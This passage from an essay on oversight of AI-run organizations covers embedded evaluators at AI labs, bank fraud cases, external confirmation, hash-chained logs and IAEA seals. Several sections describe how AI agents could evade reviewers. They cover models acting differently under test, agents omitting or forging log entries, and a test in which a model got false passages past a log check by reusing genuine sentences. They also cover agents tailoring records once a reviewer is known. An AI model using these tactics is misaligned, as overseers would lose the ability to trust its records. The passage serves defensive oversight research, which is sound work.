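She can also run tests that would be impossible with a human officer. She could ask a copy of the agent to rate an invented loan to a firm that has just lost its main customer. Then she could repeat the test many times, changing only the notes so that they say the agent itself recommended the loan. If the ratings became more favorable, she would have evidence of the same conflict of interest that Hertzberg and colleagues had to infer from seven years of bank data.

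This would show how the agent tends to behave, but not whether the furniture maker is in trouble. The copy would also need the working agent's model, instructions and stored notes, and she would have to be sure the lender had supplied the real ones. Some models may behave differently when a situation looks like a test. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, argues that evaluations must be hard to game and that outsiders may soon be unable to verify claims about loss of control without deeper access. Apollo would benefit from such access, but the point applies equally to a bank examiner who can only exchange messages with an agent.

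Five copies of the agent might all tell her that a loan is sound. Their answers are not independent, because the copies share their training and perhaps their notes.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Let m be the chance that one witness fails to reveal a hidden problem, and let c be the share of cases in which some common cause, such as a misleading note, makes all the copies give the same answer. In the other cases they answer independently. The chance that n copies all fail to reveal the problem is

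c × m + (1 − c) × m^n.

If m is 50%, five fully independent witnesses would all fail only 3% of the time. If c is 80%, five copies would all fail 41% of the time, and a thousand would all fail 40% of the time. These values of m and c are invented, and c would vary with the question. Using a model from another developer should lower c, but the studies of similar errors by Kim and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues suggest it wouldn't reach zero.

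Disagreement among copies is more informative. If she questions them separately, before they can read one another's answers, and they give three different dates for the same phone call, at least two are wrong and she has a contradiction to investigate.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two AI companies have begun to admit outside reviewers while they still have employees who know the work. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

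Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic says evaluators will be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how it builds and deploys its models. Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

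By mid-October, Anthropic had also given employee-level access to a team of six from METR. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who objected that large banks have resident examiners and rotating staff. He expected six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. That concern seems fair at a company whose systems produce far more records than its staff can read.

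OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms appear in a newsletter post by thezvi, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Depending on what an evaluation needs, the evaluators may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training). They may also talk to the researchers and engineers responsible for the work. In the post, thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised.

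Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. It will assess, among other things, whether training gave models a reason to subvert their developers' intentions and whether models attempted this during internal use. In the first stage, it will receive "selected" models and checkpoints. If OpenAI selects them, Apollo's access isn't fully independent. But Apollo can run its own tests on what it receives, and OpenAI doesn't write the results.

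The rules on interviews are tighter. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo can therefore use an engineer's remark to decide where to look, but may never be able to publish it as evidence. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

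Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports.

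Permission to question employees is of little use if they are afraid to answer. To protect trade secrets, the companies and evaluators have discussed having company staff observe the embedded teams at work. An engineer will probably say less with a colleague in the room. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, that fear would make interviews less useful.

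The evaluators also lack the authority that came with access in the bank studies. An Italian inspector could make a bank reclassify a loan, but an evaluator at OpenAI or Anthropic works under a voluntary agreement, and their main power is to publish. We therefore can't use the bank results to predict how much difference these evaluators will make.

None of these accounts describes a rule for rotating the evaluators. Apollo's assignment ends after four months, but that amounts to rotation only if another team takes over the same questions with the same access. OpenAI's four evaluators each have a different focus, so none has a clear reason to expect another to check its work. Reuters reports that the companies have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so such a bar would presumably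 apply to individuals. Evaluators could still move from one company to the other later, but fewer qualified people would be free to take over when a team's term ends.

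## Getting source documents directly from outside parties

The First National Bank of Keystone was in a West Virginia coal town of about 600 people. In the early 1990s it began buying risky home loans from lenders around the country, bundling them into securities and selling them to investors. Its books showed $107 million of assets in 1992 and $1.1 billion in 1999. Outside companies called servicers collected the borrowers' payments and kept their own records of who owned each loan.

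Keystone's examiners came from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. OCC officials told American Banker in 1999 that Keystone had given examiners doctored data and passed it off as coming directly from the servicers. In *Grant Thornton, LLP v. Federal Deposit Insurance*, Faber (2007) found after a civil trial that a bank executive had prepared false remittance reports (lists of the payments a servicer has passed on) and given them to examiners.

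In August 1999 the examiners got the real records from two servicers. These showed that Keystone did not own $515 million of the loans on its books, nearly half its reported assets, and the OCC closed the bank on September 1. The closure notice, OCC's *FDIC Announces Receivership of First National Bank of Keystone, Keystone, West Virginia* (1999), says the bank had securitized and sold the loans. An appeal judgment, Williams (2008), in *Grant Thornton, LLP v. Office of the Comptroller of the Currency*, puts the false assets at about $450 million and says they belonged to another bank.

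### What eight years of examinations had found

The OCC had examined Keystone on site every year since 1992. According to Bank Director's *The Collapse of Keystone*, examiners found in the first year that the bank lacked effective audits to verify its balances. In 1995 they found that a $130 million loan portfolio was out of balance by as much as $12 million, which they blamed on missing accounting controls and poor computer systems. By 1997 the loan database was full of errors, and examiners suspected that bank officials were "sanitizing" information before handing it over. In 1998, according to Faber, the OCC reported that Keystone had not filed an accurate quarterly statement for seven quarters and that someone was manipulating data to make the bank's capital look stronger.

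The records therefore contained plenty of traces, as Madoff's did. But they showed only that the bank's figures were unreliable, not which loans were missing, and examiners resolved each discrepancy using documents the bank supplied. The OCC responded with agreements to improve the bookkeeping and fines on directors.

The people overseeing the bank also changed. The OCC grew suspicious in September 1997 and then moved responsibility for Keystone to its special supervision and fraud unit, according to American Banker's *One Year Later Fallout from Keystone Failure Continues*. Someone forged e-mails in the name of a former examiner-in-charge to discredit him about a year after he left the agency, according to Banking Exchange's *What happened at “the bank with the backhoe”*, a review of a book about the case. The FDIC asked to join the examinations in early 1998. The OCC refused at first, but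 FDIC examiners took part in the examination that found the fraud.

In 1999 both the people and the source of evidence were new, so we can't fully separate their effects. The new source seems to have mattered more. The 1998 examinations, at least some of which probably came after the fraud unit took over, found more inaccurate reports but not the missing loans. Once the servicers' figures arrived, the gap was too large to overlook. The new examiners may have helped by being more willing to ask for those figures.

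The Treasury Department's inspector general reached a similar view in *Material loss review of the First National Bank of Keystone* (2000). According to American Banker's *Treasury*, the review concluded that examiners should probably have verified the loans earlier, "possibly as early as 1997". It also said earlier intervention might not have reduced the loss much. The inspector general's later summary of seven failed institutions, *Safety, Soundness, and Accessibility of Financial Services* (2004), lists a failure to verify information at three of them, including Keystone, and puts Keystone's cost to the deposit insurance fund at $651 million.

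The review also describes how Keystone took advantage of the examiners' schedule. Bank Director reports that in 1996 the bank delivered basic documents so late that examiners had to leave for their next bank before they could read them. An AI-run organization could use the same tactic against reviewers who rotate on fixed dates if each new reviewer has to request the documents again.

Keystone had less control over the servicers. When examiners asked permission to contact them in 1999, the bank stepped up its attempts at intimidation. Two servicers then reported that Keystone owned only $38 million of the $553 million in loans it claimed. Bank officials blamed reporting errors by the servicers, so OCC and FDIC officials visited both companies the following week and confirmed the figures. Two executives had meanwhile buried truckloads of the bank's documents in a 100-foot-long ditch, but the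 servicers' copies were out of their reach.

### How to ask an outside party

The examiners at Keystone carried out an external confirmation. Suppose a reviewer at the lender run by AI agents wants to do the same for the furniture maker's loan, which appears in the ledger with a balance of $310,000 and no missed payments. She would take six steps.

1. **She chooses the loan.** She picks it from a complete list, because agents that choose the loans can leave out the bad ones. To test whether the list is complete, she can take payments from the lender's bank statement, which she gets from the bank, and check that each borrower appears on the list.
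2. **She works out who holds the other record.** The furniture maker should know what it owes, while its bank knows what it has paid. If a servicer collects the payments, the servicer has a record too.
3. **She finds the address herself.** She might use a company register or call the firm's main switchboard. A telephone number from the loan file could lead to anyone.
4. **She asks, and the reply comes straight to her.** She asks for the balance instead of stating it, since a busy clerk may agree to whatever figure is on the page. She also asks about due dates, missed payments, collateral and any side agreement, because a correct balance says nothing about whether the lender has quietly postponed repayment.
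5. **She reconciles the reply with the ledger.** If the firm says it owes $290,000, a payment may have been in transit on the date in question. She looks for that payment on a bank statement before accepting the explanation.
6. **She pursues silence.** She writes again, telephones, and then looks for other evidence, such as payments that arrived after the date she asked about.

The last step is easy to neglect, but it matters because borrowers in trouble may be less likely to answer. Suppose she writes to all 1,000 borrowers, and 80% of the sound ones reply but only 40% of the 20 troubled ones do. She receives 792 replies, eight of them from troubled borrowers. The other 12 troubled borrowers are among the 208 who don't reply. A borrower who didn't reply is then almost six times as likely to be in trouble as one who did, so the non-repliers are a good group to check next. These reply rates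 are invented, and in some groups of borrowers, failing to reply may be unrelated to being in trouble.

American auditors of listed companies must follow much of this procedure under the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard on confirmation, AS 2310, which applies to financial years ending on or after June 15, 2025. Auditors must keep control of the process and may not let the company's internal auditors choose the items, send the requests or receive the replies. For cash held by outside parties and for receivables, which include a bank's loans, auditors must normally either ask the outside party or look directly at that party's records. If neither is feasible for receivables, they can use other evidence from outside the company. They may not rely solely on letters that ask for a reply only if the figure is wrong.

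The Board's general standard on audit evidence, AS 1105, treats evidence as more reliable if it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company and if the auditor obtains it directly. Recent amendments cover electronic information that a company receives from outside and passes on to its auditor. The auditor must find out where the information came from and test either whether the company changed it or whether the company's controls would prevent changes. Keystone's doctored servicer data is the kind of evidence these amendments address. The amendments apply to financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, so most companies will first be audited under them for 2026.

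Neither standard binds bank examiners or people who evaluate AI developers, but both show what a profession with long experience of false records now expects of its members.

### The auditor who asked and got the right answer

Keystone's auditor, Grant Thornton, had written to the same two servicers months before the examiners did. The bank had hired it after the OCC required the bank to use a national accounting firm. Grant Thornton's Italian arm also audited the Parmalat subsidiary that had the forged bank letter. Grant Thornton gave the Keystone audit its highest risk rating but issued a clean opinion in April 1999.

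The OCC later accused the firm of recklessness. According to the OCC's *Notice of Assessment of a Civil Money Penalty*, the audit manager asked each servicer for the balance of the loans it serviced at the end of 1998. Keystone's books showed one servicer, Advanta, holding $242 million of the bank's loans. Advanta didn't answer the first letter, and its reply to the second listed $6 million.

The manager called an Advanta employee, and they spoke for three minutes. The employee then sent an e-mail showing another $236 million of loans in the name of United National Bank. The manager wrote on her copy that, according to the employee, these loans belonged to Keystone. The OCC says the firm did nothing more to check who owned them.

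The two amounts add up to exactly $242 million, which may have made the explanation seem convincing. But the total would have been the same if Keystone had claimed United's loans as its own, so she could not use it to tell an innocent labelling mistake from fraud. United could have settled the question, because it had supplied the money for Keystone to buy loans on its behalf. The manager later testified that she hadn't known about this arrangement.

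The other servicer, Compu-Link, replied that it held $227 million of "Keystone loans". According to the OCC, more than $200 million of that also belonged to United. Compu-Link kept the two banks' loans in separate pools, but it had been asked only what it serviced, so its genuine, honest reply supported a false balance. The OCC argued that an auditor who understood the business would have asked who owned the loans.

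The firm also checked Keystone's interest income, mainly by comparing it with loan balances that the bank's own managers had supplied. Faber found that more than $65 million of the $98.8 million in reported interest did not exist. Checking ten payments from Compu-Link against Keystone's bank statement would have tested 80–90% of the income and taken less time than the calculation the firm's manager performed.

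The OCC's charges did not lead to a lasting finding of recklessness. An administrative judge recommended dismissing them, and when the Comptroller imposed a $300,000 penalty anyway, the appeal court vacated it. The court held that an outside audit is not a banking practice under the law the OCC had used, so it did not need to decide how good the audit was. But Williams refers to evidence that the firm relied on oral statements about the $236 million even though written messages suggested the opposite.

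After Keystone failed, the OCC told American Banker that it now required confirmation of serviced loans to come directly from the servicers. That would have kept out the doctored data, but the auditor received Advanta's reply directly and still accepted the bank's version. Someone also has to resist a convenient explanation for the reply, and that may be easier for a successor who reads it without having taken part in the telephone call.

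### When the outside party is false

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 when €1.9 billion of its reported cash could not be found. The money was supposedly in trust accounts at two Philippine banks. Both banks said that Wirecard was not their customer and that documents in their names were false. Wirecard's auditor, EY, said it had received false confirmations.

The Financial Times reported that month that EY had earlier gone more than three years without asking OCBC, a Singapore bank, to confirm up to €1 billion that Wirecard said it held there. The bank had the record of the cash, but EY relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and from the trustee who supposedly looked after the money. If that account is right, the trustee's documents gave little protection even though they came from a third party, because the trustee's own claims were part of what needed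 checking.

Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 in 2023 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies. Wirecard's former chief executive went on trial in Munich in December 2022 and denied the charges.

The Wall Street Journal reported a more recent case in October 2025. Lenders led by HPS Investment Partners, part of the asset manager BlackRock, were trying to recover more than $500 million from a group of telecommunications companies that had borrowed against money their customers supposedly owed them. The lenders allege that the invoices were fabricated and that e-mails verifying them came from internet domains that imitated those of real telecommunications firms.

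The lenders say they began to uncover the scheme in July 2025, when an HPS employee noticed something odd about the addresses. A Belgian company, BICS, then said that messages in its name were not genuine. The borrowing companies filed for bankruptcy in August. A lawyer for their owner disputed the fraud allegations, and no court had ruled on them when the Journal published its report.

If the allegations are true, the lenders asked for confirmation and got it from the wrong people. Writing to the same addresses more often would only have produced more false replies. This matters for rotation because a new reviewer usually inherits a list of contacts. If the list includes a false address, years of prompt replies to her predecessor will make it look trustworthy. She should therefore look up at least some of the addresses again in an independent source.

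A careful reviewer would have a good chance of catching an imitation domain, but other deceptions are harder to catch. A fraudster can register a real company with a website and a switchboard, so the reviewer would need to check that the company does real business, perhaps by visiting it. A bribed employee at a real bank can send a false letter from a genuine address, and asking a second department at the bank would help catch that.

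### Five tests of independent access

These cases suggest five questions to ask about any piece of evidence.

- **Who made the record?** Servicers recorded the ownership of Keystone's loans, but the bank's executives made the remittance reports that examiners saw.
- **Who carried it?** Advanta sent its report straight to the auditor, so Keystone couldn't alter it on the way.
- **Who chose it?** Even genuine replies prove little if the lender picked the borrowers.
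- **When was it fixed?** A payment record from last March is harder to tailor to a reviewer's question than a letter written after she asks.
- **Whose tool reads it?** If the lender's agents extract the figures from 1,000 genuine replies, they can misread or omit the awkward ones.

The first three tests follow from the definition of independent access. The other two matter more when AI systems can produce a plausible document within seconds and reviewers need software to read everything they receive. The reviewer can always pass the fifth test by using her own tool, although a tool built on the same model as the lender's agents may share their mistakes. The following table applies the other four tests to common kinds of outside evidence, assuming she gets it directly from its source.

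| Evidence | Who made it? | Who carried it? | Who chose it? | When was it fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrower's confirmation | The borrower, perhaps by copying the lender's statement | The borrower, if the address is genuine | The reviewer, if her list of loans is complete | After she asked |
| Credit registry entry | Whichever lender reported the loan | The registry | The reviewer | When the lender reported it, though it may correct the entry later |
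| Payment or clearing record | The bank or clearing house that moved the money or securities | The same institution | The reviewer, if she knows which accounts exist | At or soon after the transaction |
| Land or company register entry | Usually the owner, lender or company that filed it | The registry | The reviewer | When the registry accepted the filing |

Lenders write the entries in a credit registry, even when an official body runs it. In Argentina the registry was a good check on one bank's ratings because most of its borrowers also owed money to other banks, which had given their own opinions of them. If the furniture maker borrows only from the AI-run lender, its registry entry repeats what the lender's agents reported. A reviewer who checked the ledger against that entry would be comparing the agents' figure with itself, so she should count only the entries from other lenders.

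Payment records are stronger evidence, since the institution that makes them has to balance its own books every day. They would also expose the agents' habit of renewing failing loans. Suppose the lender sends the furniture maker $20,000 on Monday and the furniture maker sends it back on Tuesday. The lender's ledger may show a payment received on time, but the furniture maker's bank statement shows both transfers, and so shows that the lender supplied the money.

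A bank's record of a transfer shows that money moved but usually shows little about why. And if the borrower keeps its account at the lender, the money may never leave the lender's books, so no outside bank has a record of either transfer. A reviewer should give more attention to borrowers who bank with the lender, because the lender's agents write both sides of those transactions.

Clearing houses and depositories have the same strength for securities. The central depository's share count would probably have exposed Madoff's fictitious trades. One request can also cover every client, but a depository has no records of assets it doesn't hold.

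A land register can show whether the furniture maker owns its workshop and whether another lender has an earlier claim on it, but not what the workshop is worth or whether half the machines are idle. Company registers can show who the directors are and when a firm was founded, but the accounts on file come from the firm. Until March 2024, Britain's Companies House had little power to question what companies filed. A reviewer who looks up an address in a register may therefore find one that a fraudster supplied.

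Asking outside parties to confirm ledger entries tests only what the ledger contains. If the agents have left out money that the lender owes, no letter to a listed borrower will reveal it. The reviewer also has to start from outside records, such as payments in the lender's bank statement or claims against it in a public register, and look for the matching ledger entries. Both checks depend on finding every account. A bank will confirm the accounts she asks about, but she may never learn of one at a bank she hasn't thought to ask.

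### When the counterparty also runs on AI

An AI-run counterparty could make confirmation easier, because an agent doesn't forget to answer letters and could send the reviewer every payment and its bank reference within a minute. Many more borrowers might reply, and the reviewer could write to all 1,000 instead of a few dozen. But nobody appears to have tested how reliable such replies would be, so the risks here are inferences.

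The most likely problem is that a reply may only repeat the lender's own figure, as in the case of the furniture maker's bookkeeping agent. Suppose 20 loans have false balances, and 14 of the borrowers run accounting systems that import the lender's statement each month without comparing it with their own payments. Letters to all 20 can expose at most six of the false balances. A new reviewer who writes again next year will get the same false balances from the other 14. Detection is again capped at 30%, even though every reply is genuine and came directly from the borrower.

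To get round this, the reviewer can ask for the dates and bank references of the last six payments. That would force the borrower's agent to look at its bank records or admit that it has none. She could then compare a few of the references with the bank's statement. If the borrower's own record predates her request, she should ask for that earlier version and its change history.

A second problem arises if the lender and the borrower buy their bookkeeping from the same company, as many firms might. That company stores a single copy of each invoice or loan agreement and shows it to both sides, so their figures will always match. If its software has misread an interest rate, both sides will confirm the wrong amount in good faith. Separate ledgers may not be enough either, because agents built on the same model may misread the same contract in the same way. The reviewer therefore needs to know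 which system produced each reply, and she should read at least some of the signed contracts herself.

The same question applies to the channel used for confirmations. Auditors often send them through an electronic platform that connects them with banks, and AS 2310 requires auditors to consider whether the audited company could override the platform's controls. An AI-run lender might have less need to override those controls if its supplier also ran the platform.

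The lender's agents could also influence the borrower's agents before the reviewer writes. One might send a routine-looking message saying that the balance has changed after a correction and asking the borrower to update its records. A human bookkeeper might also comply, but an agent could update 1,000 ledgers overnight. This could happen without a conspiracy between the two systems if the borrower's agent accepts corrections from a trusted business partner without checking them. A payment record at the borrower's bank would be unaffected, because the bank has no reason to change it on the lender's word.

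Reviewers of AI developers have fewer counterparties to ask. If a developer rents its computers, the cloud provider keeps billing records. If the developer told an evaluator that it had paused a large training run for two weeks, the provider could say whether the use of its machines fell then. It probably couldn't say what the machines were doing, and it may have reasons to protect a large customer. Many of the questions evaluators most want to answer, such as whether a model tried to evade its monitors during internal use, concern events that no outside party took part in, so no counterparty has a second record to send.

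## Activity records the organization cannot rewrite

Borrowers and banks can't tell a reviewer which of the lender's agents renewed the furniture maker's loan, or what instructions that agent had, because the decision took place inside the lender. The reviewer has to rely on some log of the agents' activity. The log is better evidence if someone outside the lender keeps it, or if the lender can't change it without the reviewer noticing.

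Several outside companies may already see part of what the agents do. If the lender rents its AI model, the model's provider receives every request the agents send. The cloud company that hosts the agents can record when each program starts, and a payment system records each transfer and the account used to order it. The lender's regulator could also run a gateway, a computer that copies every message before passing it on.

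A cheaper method leaves the log with the lender and gives the regulator only a short fingerprint of it each day.

### Three entries and their digests

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string called a digest. Anyone who has the text can recalculate the digest, and even a small change to the text produces a different one. In a hash chain, each entry's digest also depends on the digest before it, so changing one entry changes every digest after it.

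Real hash functions take too long to compute by hand, so this example uses a toy rule. The rule multiplies the previous digest by 37, adds the number of the agent named in the new entry, and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 1.

On 9 May the lender's agents write three entries about the furniture maker's loan. In June someone changes the second entry to blame agent 31's action on agent 47, which the lender has retired.

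| Entry | Digest on 9 May | Digest after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 12 opens the loan file | 49 | 49 |
| Agent 31 renews the loan (changed in June to agent 47) | 844 | 860 |
| Agent 12 writes the monthly report | 240 | 832 |

The first digest is 1 × 37 + 12, or 49. The second is 49 × 37 + 31, which is 1,844 and shortens to 844. The third is 844 × 37 + 12, which is 31,240 and shortens to 240.

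On the evening of 9 May, the lender sends 240 to its regulator. A reviewer who recalculates the chain in July gets 832 instead of 240, so she can tell someone has changed the log. She needs the regulator's copy because whoever changed the entry could also have replaced 844 and 240 with 860 and 832 in the lender's file, which would have made that file consistent.

The toy rule is easy to cheat because many different entries give the same three digits. SHA-256, a common hash function, gives a 64-character digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same digest. The digest also discloses almost nothing about the borrowers, so the lender has little reason to object to a daily deposit. But a deposit protects records only against later changes. If an agent changes a morning entry at noon, the evening's digest will match the changed version.

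### A false entry and a missing one

Now suppose agent 31 renews the loan but the log names agent 47 from the start. The digests are 49, 860 and 832. The lender deposits 832 that evening, and the reviewer gets 832 in July.

Or suppose the log leaves out the renewal. The two remaining entries give 49 and then 825, the lender deposits 825, and the reviewer also gets 825. Both logs pass because nobody changed them after the deposit.

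*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed this with working software. An AI agent runs inside a harness, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools and writes the log. The researchers added a hash chain to the log of a coding harness called aider. They made the harness leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and add a sentence the model never wrote in another 14. The hash chain still verified in all 28 runs.

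They also looked at 16 software frameworks for running agents. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen had nothing of the kind, and the other three had only a log that the framework itself wrote. An AI model made these judgements from the source code, and a model from another company also found no framework that met the standard.

A log can be incomplete without any attempt to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. Such rejections, or similar ones, left gaps in the logs of 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs with one model. Every log looked orderly, and Dai and colleagues noticed the gaps only because they had kept a second record.

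### What a verified log can settle

The hash chain tests integrity, but integrity can't make up for missing entries, as Zhao (2026) explains in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. In Zhao's example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. Before anyone can check this claim, the firm has to specify the policy, the period, the records needed to settle it, who writes each record, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The possible verdicts are that the records support the claim, contradict it, or leave it undecidable.

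Suppose an agent sends two emails in March, both with approval. In a second scenario, it also sends a third without approval and doesn't log it. The agent's log is the same in both cases, so a reviewer who has only that log can't tell whether every email was approved and must answer "undecidable", even if every signature and digest is correct. If the mail gateway belongs to another team and has recorded three emails, the reviewer can tell the two cases apart.

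Disproving such a claim takes less evidence than supporting it. A single email from the agent disproves it if a complete record of approvals contains none for that email. To support the claim, the reviewer needs evidence that would have revealed any unapproved email. At the lender, she might prove that one renewal lacked approval long before she could certify that all the others had it.

A recorded approval may also be weaker evidence than it seems. In another of Zhao's examples, the agent's own chat window logs that a person clicked to confirm an email, but the separate server that issues permissions has no matching approval, and under the firm's policy the click doesn't count. Even a proper approval wouldn't show what the person understood when giving it. Zhao constructed these cases for teaching and hasn't tested the method in real reviews.

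Even an unaltered, complete and true log might not give reviewers the information they need. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) considers a firm with two agents. One is allowed to read confidential papers about a deal, and the other is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. A log that shows a permitted read and a permitted message doesn't show whether the message contained anything from the papers.

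Janssen concludes that a log can settle a factual question only if it classifies events in the terms of the question, for example by marking which papers were confidential. The log must also record the link on which the answer depends, such as whether the message drew on those papers. He describes the benefit as "legibility, not truthfulness", because an organization can label false entries as neatly as true ones. He argues this from examples, and has not reported results from a planned experiment in which panels of experts would work from different kinds of log.

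The same gap could appear at the lender. Suppose agent 12 read an email on 3 May in which the furniture maker reported losing its largest customer, and agent 31 renewed the loan on 9 May. If the log doesn't show what agent 31 received, a reviewer can't tell whether the lender concealed a known problem or failed to pass on the email.

### Comparing the log with a second record

Dai and colleagues kept their second record outside the harness, at the two points where it had to interact with something else. They logged every message between the harness and the model, and every program the harness started or file it changed. Software then compared this record with the harness's own log in both directions. Items found only in the outside record had been omitted from the log, and items found only in the log had been invented or altered.

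The comparison caught all 28 falsehoods that the hash chain had missed. In a harder test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before the runs, and the software was given one log at a time. It caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms for invented or altered entries on 84 unaltered logs.

People and AI models did much worse when they had only the log to read. On another set of 115 altered logs, with three people reading each, the majority flagged 37% of the altered versions and 10% of the originals. One AI model flagged 49% of the altered versions and 5% of the originals, and another flagged 85% and 42%. The alterations were deliberately careful, so cruder ones would presumably be easier to spot. Even so, the gap suggests that giving a reviewer a second record can help far more than having a new reviewer read the first one.

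A record of messages can still contain false information. Dai and colleagues built a harness that changed a failed software test's result to a pass before either the model or the log received it, so the message record contained the false result. But their record of programs included the failure code that the test itself had returned, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred. At the lender, if one agent sent another a false account balance, the gateway would copy the message accurately, and the reviewer would need the bank's record to discover that the balance was wrong.

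In a further test, an AI model that knew the rules for comparing records tried to add 100 false passages without detection. The original check caught all 65 that the model wrote from scratch but missed all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log. A stricter check caught all 50 attempts in the second of two rounds, but it also flagged two of 21 honest logs from one harness. An organization that knows how its reviewer compares records can look for such gaps, so the rules will need regular revision.

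The method also assumes that whoever keeps the second record is honest. If the lender runs the gateway, it controls the gateway's log too. Dai and colleagues addressed this by asking the model's provider for its own copies of 708 calls, all of which matched their record exactly. A reviewer could make a similar check on a lender that rents its model, if the provider keeps copies and will release them. A company that develops and runs its own models has no outside provider to supply such copies.

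All of this evidence comes from coding tasks that lasted at most seven minutes, and the outside record took up at least as much space as the logs it checked. Nobody has shown how well the comparison works over a year of lending. The outside record also covers only what passes through the monitored points, so it misses anything an agent does by another route.

### Fixing the file before naming the reviewer

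No study in this literature tests rotation together with deposited digests, so any claim about their combined effect is an inference. Suppose the lender deposits a digest of its full log with the regulator every evening. On 1 June the regulator draws the name of the next reviewer, and she asks for the log up to 31 May. She recalculates the digest and compares it with the one deposited on 31 May. If they match, nobody rewrote the log to suit her after her name was drawn.

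The lender can still tailor what its agents write after 1 June, so she should treat later entries separately, particularly those that explain earlier events. The lender can also write every entry with reviewers in general in mind, but it can't tailor entries to a particular reviewer's habits before it has that reviewer's name.

Fixed records also make it easier to judge the reviewers. If this year's reviewer finds a suspicious entry from last year, the digest shows whether that entry was in the log her predecessor reviewed. Without the digest, he could say the entry was added later, and he might be right. Fixed records therefore give a reviewer more reason to fear that a successor will discover what he let pass, but only for problems that left a trace in the log.

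A second record can contain traces of problems that are missing from the organization's own files. Five of the lender's 20 troubled loans left a trace in its files. Suppose that in four of the other 15 cases, the borrower emailed bad news and the agents left the email out of the file. A reviewer with the gateway's log could then find up to nine of the 20 problems, which raises the detection ceiling from 25% to 45%. She would still have to call or visit the remaining 11 borrowers, because they never wrote.

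The lender could also lose a log instead of changing it. The digest would prove that the log had existed but couldn't be used to restore it. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes that a software development system refuse to release any code change without a signed record of the agents' work that passes verification. A regulator could similarly count a missing log against the lender. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, which sells software in this field, and their paper describes a design without reporting how it performed in use.

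### Seals and cameras at nuclear plants

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already works with organizations that keep their own records. It checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Each plant's operator records what material it holds. Inspectors then count items such as fuel rods and containers, measure them, and compare the results with the operator's figures, as Nuclear Engineering International describes.

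The IAEA reports that it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites in 2024. That is little more than two per site on average, so instruments have to cover much of the time between visits. Older IAEA figures list more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. According to *Containment and Surveillance* (2021), safeguards agreements let the agency use its own seals and install its own cameras where the parties have agreed on the details.

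A seal shows that someone has opened a container, though it can't prevent them from opening it. A newer type of seal has a unique pattern etched into its surface, according to Nuclear Engineering International, so that nobody can replace a broken seal with a copy. A deposited digest similarly shows whether someone has changed a log, but it doesn't show that the log was accurate to begin with. A seal on a drum also doesn't show that the operator filled the drum with what the label says, so inspectors measure the contents as well.

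Some plants are so automated that separate instruments for inspectors would be too expensive, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) shares equipment with the operator. *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator* (Tolk, Merkle and Aparo, 2008) and *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) explain what makes the shared readings trustworthy. The four writers worked at the IAEA and at Sandia, an American government laboratory.

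- **Assume that the operator will cheat.** Before approving a device, experts look for ways to defeat it. They assume that the plant's operator has the support of its government, a copy of the device, and full information about it except for the passwords and secret keys.
- **Keep it under seal.** The operator can't open the device unless an IAEA inspector is present. The agency approves all software updates and normally installs them itself.
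- **Sign the data early.** The device adds a digital signature to each reading as close to the sensor as possible, before anyone has a chance to change it. After that the reading can travel over ordinary cables, and at one site the host country's own computers stored the signed data.
- **Get the operator's figure first.** The operator declares how much material it has before it sees the shared instrument's reading.

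The last rule matters because every instrument has some error. Suppose a drum holds 100 kg and the instrument reads 99 kg. An operator who saw the reading first could declare 99 kg and remove the other kilogram. Similarly, a reviewer at the lender should collect the agents' log before she shows the lender what the gateway recorded. Otherwise, the agents could fill only the gaps she can see.

Operators often ask the agency's inspectors, "Why don't you trust us?" Tolk and Zendel reply that the trust operators want would often let them alter the equipment or the data, so nobody could call the agency's conclusions independent. They add that without protection against tampering, "I don't know" is the only valid answer to whether anyone has ever tried it.

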